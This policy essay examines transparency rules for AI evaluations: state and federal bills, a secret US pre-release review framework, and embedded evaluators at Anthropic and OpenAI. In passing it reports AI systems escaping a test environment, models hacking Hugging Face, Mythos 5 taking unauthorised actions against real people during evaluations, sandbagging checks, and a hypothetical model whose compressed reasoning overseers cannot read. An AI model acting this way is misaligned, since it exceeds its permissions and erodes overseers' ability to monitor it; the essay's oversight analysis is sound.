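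The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, who announced its outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three proposals, but most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect. Government evaluators don't depend on the developer for their next contract, but their findings would be government records from the start, so public access would depend heavily on the rules for disclosing such records.

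### Arguments over publication

One argument for publication is that outsiders can check very little today. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups told Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into whether AI companies follow even their own commitments. They asked for compulsory, independent audits because companies decide how much to disclose under voluntary transparency. The New York bills would address this complaint directly, since the verifier would check whether companies keep their commitments.

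Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, made a similar argument about accidents. In a statement released by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, she said an AI system's escape from its developer's test environment that week was "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The bill would make less public than her statement suggests. Developers would report such incidents confidentially to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department's annual report to Congress and the President would contain only anonymised totals. The public might read about an incident in a later assessment, if the developer didn't redact it.

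OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The July text pairs those audits with publication of a redacted report, so OpenAI would find it awkward to argue that publication is unworkable. Anthropic has circulated its own federal bill. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

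Companies that resist publishing audits usually argue that the audits contain commercial secrets. This justifies removing passages from a report but not keeping the whole report private. The California Chamber of Commerce also wants to protect "shareholder interests", which would go much further and could let a company withhold even the fact that it skipped a test.

Another objection is that the audits may not be good enough to publish. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation because its audits and comparable transparency reports rely on methods that don't yet exist. If two IVOs measure biological risk differently, readers who compare their reports may draw the wrong conclusion about which developer is safer. This is a serious problem for the FRONTIER Act's assessments of whether safeguards are adequate. It matters much less in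 New York, because Tarn doesn't need new evaluation methods to find out that Larkfield didn't run a test.

Companies also dislike having to satisfy several governments. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, another co-sponsor, promoted the FRONTIER Act as a uniform standard in place of fifty state ones. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois account for about 40% of the American AI market, Dougherty (2026) reported, so few large developers could avoid their rules. Larkfield might have to pay for one audit in Illinois and another in New York. The duplication would be useful to readers, because if the skipped test appeared in Tarn's New York summary but not in Larkfield's Illinois summary, they could see what Larkfield had left out.

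### What an agency can do with the full report and the public can't

An official who reads Tarn's full report can sue Larkfield over the skipped test, demand documents or check whether the public summary is fair. A customer who reads the summary can't do these things but can stop buying from Larkfield, and a reporter can ask why it skipped the test. Neither needs the state office's permission. If the office read the report and did nothing, outsiders could criticise it for that only if a summary had been published.

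Giving an agency a report also creates a risk that someone else will obtain it. New York's Freedom of Information Law lets people request records that state agencies hold. Section 87(2) of the Public Officers Law lists what an agency may withhold, including trade secrets and information that could endanger someone's life or safety. The bills would add verifiers' reports to that list.

Without the new exemption, a reporter could ask the state office for Tarn's report. Officials would have to identify the trade secrets in it, probably with detailed objections from Larkfield's lawyers, and release the rest. They might release a training method by mistake, and developers that feared this would show their verifiers less. These are fair reasons for some protection.

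But the exemption would cover the whole report, including passages that aren't sensitive. Since the law already protects trade secrets, the exemption would mainly let the office withhold everything else, such as the sentence about the skipped test. The public would then have to rely entirely on Tarn's summary, even if it was vague.

The FRONTIER Act's exemption does less harm. It shields IVO reports and supporting materials held by the Commerce Department from federal records requests, but the developer would already have published a redacted copy. The exemption covers only material submitted under the section on IVOs, and the department would receive the unredacted compliance audit under a different section. To withhold it, officials would probably have to rely on the ordinary exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

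New York's second protection is that officials would inspect the report on request, and the company wouldn't have to file it. If the report never leaves Larkfield's offices, a hacker can't steal it from the state, and there may be no agency copy for the public to request. An official's notes might still be open to a public request, because the exemption covers only the verifier's report. However, officials have to know when to ask for the report. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, IVO assessments go to the Commerce Department automatically, through a secure system that the department must set up.

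New York could fix most of this with two small amendments. One would have verifiers notify the state office whenever they find noncompliance, without sending the details, so that officials know which reports to inspect. The other would limit the records exemption to passages that a verifier may lawfully leave out of the summary. A reporter who suspected that Tarn's summary was too favourable could then request the non-exempt parts of any report the office held.

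## The US government's unpublished reviews of AI models

The federal government already reviews some AI models before release, but it has shown the rules only to selected companies. By contrast, anyone can read what the New York and federal bills would require of developers.

### What the June order set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 and gave officials 60 days to carry out its main provisions on AI models. They had to devise classified tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", such as its skill at hacking, and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator.

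Officials also had to write a voluntary framework for developers. As Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) describes it, a developer would ask the government whether its model is covered, then give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access. "Trusted partners" could also use the model before its general release. The order doesn't classify this framework, but it doesn't require anyone to publish it.

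Even the developer may learn little from a review. Under the order, the government shares assessment results with developers only "as appropriate", according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). Larkfield could hand over its model L-5, wait a month and learn only that the government considers it a covered model.

Developers also have reason to doubt how voluntary the reviews are. On 12 June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with an export-control directive, and Anthropic suspended worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government at first let only some trusted partners, whom it did not name, use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on 30 June. It issued the directive under a legal power separate from the reviews, but any developer deciding whether to volunteer for a review would remember it.

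### The testing centre's paused reports

Before the order, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, evaluated some models before release and published information about their capabilities. A week after Trump signed it, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. CAISI would continue to test models and work with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's story.

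The instruction reportedly came amid concern that people could use advanced models, including Mythos, to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. That concern would justify removing dangerous details from a report, but it's a weak reason to stop publishing reports altogether.

In November the Associated Press reported that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). If it starts publishing again, readers may wonder how much the White House influenced its conclusions.

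### A framework for invited companies only

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete but wouldn't describe it. The official said that unclassified documents were not necessarily ones that "we are going to broadcast" to everyone.

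The next day, officials went through the framework with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only companies taking part in the process would see the details. Officials also told the companies that they would hold a public event to promote the framework, according to the news site Semafor.

Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which cites people briefed on those meetings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review. Meanwhile, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs who uses it, and employees have limited access. The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download, although officials told companies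 that they might add them later (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026).

### The coalition letter and the lawsuit

In early September more than two dozen organisations asked the White House to publish the framework. The signatories included conservative-leaning groups such as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, and the consumer groups Free Press and Public Citizen (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). They agreed that secrecy could damage public trust and entrench the largest AI companies, and that Congress should also see the rules, though they would probably disagree about how strict those rules should be.

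On 7 August, the non-profit group Protect Democracy sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) to four federal agencies. It asked for the framework's text, the companies involved and the legal authority for the reviews. It also asked for the equivalent records on GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and AI companies coordinate repairs to software vulnerabilities. The group sued on 1 September.

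By the middle of the month, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had released 132 pages, nearly all of them blanked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except the names of two officials involved in the discussions: Michael Kratsios, the office's director, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied for all four agencies that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would withhold every page. It supplied an index describing the records, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises that index.

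| What Protect Democracy asked for | What the index lists | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework's text | A seven-page document dated 31 July | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileged government communications |
| The trusted partners | 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all | National security, the same 2015 law, and confidential commercial information |
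| The legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE | A seven-page draft executive order dated 24 May | Privileged government communications |
| The terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE | No record with that description | None |

The national security ground is surprising because that exemption protects only properly classified information, and in August the White House official had implied that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been wrong, or the government may have classified the document later. According to the letter, officials also couldn't separate out any part of the framework for release. This is hard to believe, because its main terms had been in the press for almost three months.

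The Trump administration refused to release information on an AI testing framework despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, The Information reported (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the claimed exemptions. The framework remains unpublished in early December.

### What outsiders can learn about a review

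| Layer | What outsiders know | What they don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Some of the companies at the August briefing, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia | Which models each company has submitted, which reviews it declined, and who the trusted partners are |
| Terms | The outline that leaked to the press | The text, the threshold and the legal authority |
| Result | Nothing official | Which models are covered, and what the reviewers concluded |
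| Evidence | The tests concern cyber capabilities | The tests themselves, the scores and how reliable they are |
| Developer's response | Whatever the developer chooses to announce | Whether it changed, delayed or restricted a model because of the review |

Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that companies at the August briefing agreed to the arrangement. But customers can't tell from this agreement whether the government has reviewed a particular model. If L-5 goes on sale, it may have done well in a review or fallen below the threshold, or Larkfield may never have submitted it. Under the MONITOR Act, L-5 would need approval before release, so customers could infer more from its being on sale.

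Without seeing the tests, outsiders also can't judge whether a good result means much. Aya Ibrahim, a fellow at the research group AI Now Institute, made this complaint in the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. She added that the public wouldn't know if companies were building potentially harmful capabilities that governments or other organisations with early access then used.

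Even bank supervision is less secretive than this, because the criteria behind the confidential ratings are public.

### Why the government might want secrecy

In its October letter, the government claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It didn't explain how, at least in Bot Mutiny's account. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* gives a plausible explanation: adversaries who read the framework would learn what the reviewers do and don't check. A hostile government could then look for dangerous uses that the reviewers had overlooked.

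The government says it derived the lists of trusted partners from confidential customer lists that AI companies submitted. A customer list can be a trade secret, because a rival could use it to approach the same buyers. Naming the partners might also show hackers where to look for a powerful model before its release.

Keeping the document private might also make it easier to revise, and officials were still considering in August whether to include open models. But agencies routinely revise public rules, and they could publish the current version with a date on it.

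### What secrecy costs the companies outside the room

Suppose Larkfield plans to release L-5 on 1 October, but officials didn't invite it to the August briefing. A rival that attended knows to submit a nearly finished model by 1 September and to plan for a month in which its engineers can hardly use it. Larkfield has to piece this together from press reports and doesn't submit L-5 until 20 September. If the government takes the full 30 days, Larkfield releases L-5 on 20 October, 19 days late.

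The review is voluntary, so Larkfield could skip it. Semafor reported industry concern that companies that hadn't been briefed might do so because they didn't know enough about the process. If they did, secrecy would leave the government with fewer models to review.

Nolan reported that some developers of open models fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval, although others think open developers will benefit from having fewer hurdles. An approval can influence buyers even if they don't know what the government tested.

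Nobody outside the government can check whether it treats companies alike. Suppose it finishes reviewing a rival's model in ten days, but keeps Larkfield's model, L-5, for 30 and then asks Larkfield to sell it only to trusted partners. L-5 may be more dangerous, or officials may be favouring the rival. Larkfield couldn't tell which, and Congress and the courts would struggle to find out. In its records request, Protect Democracy raised the concern that companies' political donations could affect their treatment, but it did not claim to have found that they did.

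Secrecy also makes independent evaluators' work harder. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, evaluators and companies began looking for ways to prevent a repeat. Protect Democracy argues that these evaluators and companies can't tell whether the government already tests for this kind of failure, or whether their own safeguards conflict with government requirements. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the hack in August, which is more than the government has released about its rules.

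### Secret criteria and secret findings

The security argument is much stronger for withholding some findings than for withholding the rules of the review. If reviewers discover that L-5 can break into hospital computers through an unrepaired flaw, the government has good reason to withhold the details until the hospitals have fixed it. In the meantime, it could disclose that it has reviewed L-5, when the review ended and whether it asked Larkfield for changes.

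An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing that a review lasts 30 days or which officials conduct it. The framework may contain some sensitive details, such as where the government stores the models, but officials could redact those. The Next Web similarly distinguishes a review's parameters, which the government could publish, from the contents of its tests.

The contents of the benchmarks need protection from developers that might train their models on them. The executive order classifies the benchmarking process, and Protect Democracy isn't asking for the benchmarks or thresholds to be disclosed.

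Whether to publish the threshold is a harder question. Developers who knew the threshold could adjust a model to score just below it, but without it they can't predict whether a model will be covered. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified process with the EU AI Act, whose criteria for classifying risk are public. The comparison is limited because the EU's criteria don't depend on a secret test of hacking ability. The US government could keep the exact score secret and describe in general terms what a model above the threshold can do.

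The government could publish its criteria for choosing trusted partners, how many there are, and whether any are foreign governments, even if their names must stay secret. It may be entitled to withhold its lawyers' advice, but it could name the statute it relies on without revealing that advice.

### The British review that Anthropic declined

On 9 September 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Some people in Britain feared that only the US government would get to review such models. The article gives no explanation from Anthropic.

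Anthropic may have had a good reason. The US framework is supposed to give the government exclusive access to models for up to 30 days, and Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute might have had to wait.

Anthropic might also have worried about the institute's testing. Nolan reported that models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cybersecurity evaluations in July, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safety filters. Anthropic might also have expected an unflattering result. These explanations are guesses, and outsiders have no good way to tell which is right.

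On the day of Semafor's report, Anthropic announced that it would give "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. The announcement did not mention that Anthropic had turned down another review. A company can seem more open than it is by publicising only the reviews it accepts. California's SB 53 does not require developers to disclose that they turned an evaluator away.

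A public register could include refusals without revealing anything about a model's design. An entry might read, "Larkfield declined the UK institute's request to test L-5 in September because the US government had exclusive access. The institute may test it from 21 October." The register would need to cover only requests from government institutes and licensed verifiers, since a developer can't reasonably accept every stranger's offer to test its models. The institute could also publish its own list of refusals, but it might hesitate to embarrass companies whose cooperation it needs for the next test.

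## Who controls publication when evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have both let outside evaluators into the company and promised them freedom to publish. In practice, the evaluators' conclusions are better protected than their evidence, because both companies can remove confidential facts from a report. Anthropic also approves reports by firms it hasn't worked with before.

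### The promises of September 2026

In the September essay that Gyges quotes, Amodei says embedded evaluators would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Developers guard their training methods closely, so these evaluators would see many more trade secrets than someone who only tests a finished model.

Amodei also said that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). On an ordinary reading, a company that makes either promise can't rewrite or block a conclusion, but it may still be able to redact the facts that support it. Suppose Tarn's evaluators, working inside Larkfield, conclude that Larkfield's staff check too little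 of the code that AI writes for them. Larkfield could let them publish that conclusion, redact every number that supports it and claim to have kept Amodei's promise.

### What METR had accepted before

METR had already published work on AI companies under weaker terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and any of them could withdraw partway through. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It notified the companies by sending them a draft one week before publication, but did not ask for their approval.

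Anthropic had more power over a later review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could veto publication or redact any part. The three reviewers, from METR, worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report of August. Anthropic removed nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented but kept all their conclusions.

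Even an unused veto limits what readers can infer. The public might never hear of a review that Anthropic blocked, so several published reviews without redactions wouldn't prove that the company never blocks one. Evaluators who know about a veto may also soften a criticism before the company sees it. Nothing suggests that METR did so here, but readers have only METR's own account to rely on.

### The October negotiations

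The companies were slower to give up control than their promises implied. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

Anthropic told Reuters that this account didn't fit all of its work. It said evaluators it had worked with before had controlled their own methods, findings and publication decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the veto that Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed a week later, because Anthropic had been working with METR for about a year. Perhaps Anthropic was describing its usual practice, while METR was describing what the terms allowed, which would matter more in a serious dispute.

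OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts. But a small cut can do as much damage as a large one. Suppose an evaluator, Tarn, reports that testers got past the safeguards on Larkfield's model L-4 in 31 of 1,200 attempts. Larkfield could hide how well the safeguards work by deleting those two numbers.

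### Anthropic's October terms for METR

Anthropic announced new terms for METR on 15 October. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, roughly what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams have. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

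Under these terms Anthropic can't veto publication. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. This right to comment is valuable because Anthropic would have to defend itself in public if METR wrote that the company had cut three passages, one of them unreasonably.

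The next major report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), had different terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether the findings depended significantly on it.

"Any non-public information" covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees, which is far more than a few narrow categories. The terms may differ because METR agreed to its own before Anthropic announced the new ones in October. METR's staff began this work on 12 August and finished on 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anyone who had read only the October announcement would have thought METR was freer to publish than it was. METR avoided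 this confusion by stating the terms at the top of its report, and other evaluators should do the same.

### Accenture's pay and Anthropic's sign-off

In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work but says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, and was in early talks with Hugging Face in October.

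Not all of these evaluators get METR's terms. Stan writes that Anthropic told Reuters it keeps a right to review and sign off reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. Accenture seems to be one of these firms. The right to sign off a report includes the right to refuse, so it gives Anthropic editorial control.

Anthropic's reason is partly fair. A firm that has never tested a frontier model might conclude that a model is safe when the test was broken, and publishing that result would help nobody. But Anthropic could correct mistakes without a right of approval. Accenture could print Anthropic's objections in an appendix, as the PCAOB does with audit firms' replies, and let readers judge who is right. If Anthropic does keep the right of approval, it could at least set an end date for the learning period.

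Accenture therefore has more reason than METR to please Anthropic and less freedom to criticise it. METR took no payment for its November report but accepted free tokens, the units companies use to charge for their models. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used them mostly for data analysis.

### OpenAI's November agreements

In mid-November 2026, OpenAI announced its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

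Delaying publication is reasonable when the finding is a security flaw that the company can fix, but it is more harmful when the finding concerns a model about to go on sale. Suppose Tarn finishes its report on 3 November, and Larkfield asks for a 60-day delay and releases L-5 on 10 November. Customers would use the model for more than seven weeks before they could read the report on 2 January. Tarn could reduce the harm by announcing on 3 November that it has finished a report and that Larkfield has asked to delay publication until 2 January.

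| | METR at Anthropic | Newer firms at Anthropic, such as Accenture | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools | Accenture's evaluators also work inside the company | An agreed scope for each |
| Payment | None for the November report, but free tokens | Anthropic pays Accenture | – |
| Approval | No veto under the October terms | Anthropic reviews and signs off reports | Assessors publish independently |
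| Redaction | Any non-public information in the November report; narrow categories under the October terms | Anthropic can withhold its approval | Confidential information |
| Delay | – | Possible, because Anthropic must sign off | OpenAI can ask for one |
| Right to say that something was cut | Yes, and under the October terms METR can also say whether the cut was justified | – | Yes for large cuts, OpenAI said in October |

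The dashes mark points that these accounts leave open. Readers of an assessor's report on OpenAI would want to know who paid for it, and the companies could disclose that in one sentence.

### Why the companies want control

Reuters reports that both companies fear embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. An evaluator who has spent weeks inside a company will remember which training ideas worked and which wasted a year, and could unintentionally pass that knowledge on when later advising a competitor. Both companies have a lot to lose because they are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in stock-market listings.

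Published details can leak secrets too, even a single figure for computing power. Suppose rivals think that a model like L-5 takes about 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and Tarn reveals that Larkfield needed only a quarter of that. The rivals now know that a more efficient method exists and is worth looking for, even though Tarn hasn't described it.

The same number would also be useful to the public. L-5 took 5 × 10^25 operations, half of SB 53's threshold, so the law's duties might not apply to it, and readers would want to know that. Tarn could say that L-5 is below the threshold without giving the exact figure, although rivals would still learn something from that.

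### Observers and bans on working at two labs

The companies and evaluators have discussed two safeguards against leaks, according to one of Reuters' sources. Company employees could watch the embedded teams work, and evaluators embedded at one company could be barred from working at another at the same time.

An observer could stop an evaluator from photographing a screen, but would also hear every conversation. An engineer who wants to tell Tarn that Larkfield skipped a test may stay silent if a colleague from the legal department is in the room. The observer would also learn what Tarn is looking for, and could warn managers before Tarn finds it. Larkfield could instead prevent much of the copying by issuing laptops that block downloads, and leave the interviews private.

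A ban on working at two companies could apply to whole organisations or only to individuals. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a ban on organisations would force it to choose between them. If the ban applied only to individuals, METR could send a separate team to each company, but an evaluator could still leave one company and start at the other days later, remembering what they had learned. A waiting period would address that problem better. New York's bills include a similar provision for verifiers' staff who want to work for a frontier developer.

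Waiting periods, though, limit the already small pool of people who can do this work well. They also make it harder for evaluators to work inside several companies, and those who have done so are best placed to notice when one company has unusually weak safeguards.

### METR's confidentiality rules and two security incidents

METR has fairly strict confidentiality rules of its own. In February, METR (2026) described six levels, from public information to material that only one project team can see. Staff give each unreleased model an animal codename and use it even with colleagues who know which company made the model. Only researchers working on an evaluation can see the model's outputs. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

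Some of these rules also keep the public from learning who takes part. METR's staff are not allowed to reveal which developer's unreleased model they are testing. They can't even confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because people could then work out by elimination which models it does have. This secrecy makes sense before a model is released, but afterwards the developer has much less reason to hide that METR tested it.

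Hackers can also steal a company's secrets from its evaluators. In August, METR (2026) published an account of two incidents. In March, attackers found a web application that a researcher had built largely with AI on a personal cloud server. A flaw had silently disabled its login check. The attackers took a key that gave access to publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its evaluations normally use enormous numbers of tokens and it wasn't paying for these.

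The second incident came closer to the companies' secrets. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried to trick staff into revealing their passwords. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database through its public website. The database was meant to hold results only from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some sensitive output. An independent researcher found the bug and reported it. METR says the attackers had incidentally reached the exposed page, but it found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read any private data.

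METR responded by hiring a head of security, moving its public services away from its internal systems and increasing its monitoring. It also holds a SOC 2 Type 1 certification, but companies that share their secrets with it could reasonably ask for the more thorough Type 2 examination.

The incidents are a stronger argument for better security at evaluators than for control over publication. A hacker can steal anything an evaluator stores, published or not, so a right to approve Tarn's report would not protect Larkfield from theft. Larkfield would be safer if it kept its most sensitive files on its own machines and let Tarn read them there.

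### When the secret is also the evidence

Someone with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that information about a model's risk can overlap with what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions. METR puts both kinds of information in its most sensitive class of company data, which includes internal incidents as well as architectures, training processes and release dates. A rival may learn something useful from an incident at Larkfield, but the public has a strong interest in knowing about it.

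Suppose Larkfield discovers that L-5 costs less to run if training rewards it for writing its reasoning in a compressed shorthand, but the safety staff who read this reasoning for signs of trouble can now follow only about a third of it. Tarn wants to publish the finding and could word it in several ways.

| What Tarn publishes | What the public learns about the risk | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|
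| "Larkfield rewarded short notes in the last tenth of training. This cut L-5's running costs by 40%, but staff can read only a third of its reasoning." | How much the staff miss, and why | The method and what it saves |
| "After [a training change], staff can read only a third of L-5's reasoning." | How much the staff miss | That Larkfield accepted less readable reasoning, probably in return for something |
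| "[A training change] has made L-5 harder to oversee." | That there is a problem, but not how serious it is | Very little |
| "[Redacted.] Our conclusion depends on this passage." | That some important evidence is missing | Almost nothing |

The second version is probably the best, because the public needs to know that staff can't read two-thirds of the reasoning, and a rival can't copy the method from that fraction. But Larkfield could object that a competent rival would guess the method from the word "training" and the loss of readability. Larkfield might be right, and Tarn couldn't prove otherwise without discussing the secret in public. METR had a similar problem in November, when it found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

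If Larkfield insists on the last version, outside researchers can neither check whether Tarn measured readability properly nor repeat the measurement on another model. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at Hugging Face, has argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, wants some of this information to reach competitors. Companies find it hard, socially and legally, to share detailed safety work in private, so they mostly learn about each other's methods from published work. If Larkfield found a way to make the shorthand readable again, its rivals should copy it, but they might also learn the cheaper training method from a full explanation of the repair. Cotra accepts that redactions for intellectual property make complete transparency impossible. METR's report on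 the hack, for example, described METR's methods but didn't include its prompts or code.

Cotra also points out that published evidence helps outsiders judge the evaluators. A company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator if other scientists could see how little that evaluator had tested. Accenture therefore has a reason to want publication too. It is new to the work, and careful evidence would earn it more trust than a verdict that Anthropic had approved.

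### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also depend on what the company's staff will tell them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out, and that an investigation had found the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

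The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI's rules allowed. The two accounts may describe the same messages, since an employee could give an evaluator relevant evidence and still break a rule on how to send it. Either way, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell METR, which became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors the following month. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report to the Attorney General but has no similar protection for employees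 who report to a private evaluator.

A company could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing a short rule on what staff may share. Larkfield's might allow employees to answer any question from Tarn within the agreed scope, require them to use a secure channel for training details, and promise not to punish honest mistakes. Evaluators could then report whether staff felt free to talk. Anthropic has encouraged employees to treat METR's staff like colleagues, which is a good start but does not protect those employees from dismissal.

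### Parliament asks for the redacted evidence

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of a British House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic asking to see what it had removed from METR's November report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company wouldn't share the material with the committee because it was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other AI developers. White accepted that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

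That reply contains two arguments. One is that rivals would profit at Anthropic's expense. The other, only implicit in the letter, is that AI may already be advancing dangerously fast and that publishing ways to speed it up would make this worse. The second deserves more weight, because Anthropic can't accept a danger on other people's behalf. But both are arguments against showing the evidence to other AI developers, so they don't count against showing it to a parliamentary committee, which doesn't build AI models.

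Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that Anthropic might have a case against publication, but not against confidential disclosure to a committee whose job is scrutiny. He also thought Anthropic's reasoning strengthened the concern that AI companies put competition before public safety.

METR's staff have already seen the redacted evidence, so Anthropic can't argue that showing it to any outsider destroys its secrecy. It could argue that each extra reader makes a leak more likely, and that a committee of MPs would be harder to sue than an evaluator under contract. Anthropic could reduce the risk of a leak by letting a few committee members or their technical advisers read the report at its London office without taking a copy.

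## METR's published assessments and what was redacted from them

The cuts Byrne asked about are much larger than those METR found in its earlier reviews of Anthropic. In 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic removed a few passages at a time, and METR mostly agreed with its reasons. METR also relied on private evidence whose omission was not visible in the published documents, so readers could easily overlook it.

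### What came out of the reports on OpenAI

METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, after OpenAI had reviewed the text. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Lucas Sato of METR listed what had been cut: details and exact wording of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI on 1 August. Sato said that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone. He thought this kind of review was reasonable for a public document that METR didn't intend as formal oversight.

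According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to the checklist made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading. Suppose Tarn asks Larkfield whether it ever trained L-4 to hide its reasoning, and Larkfield replies that it did not do so "deliberately". Readers who can't see that wording can't tell that Larkfield answered a narrower question. The reasoning extracts were also evidence, because METR used an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning to judge that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose.

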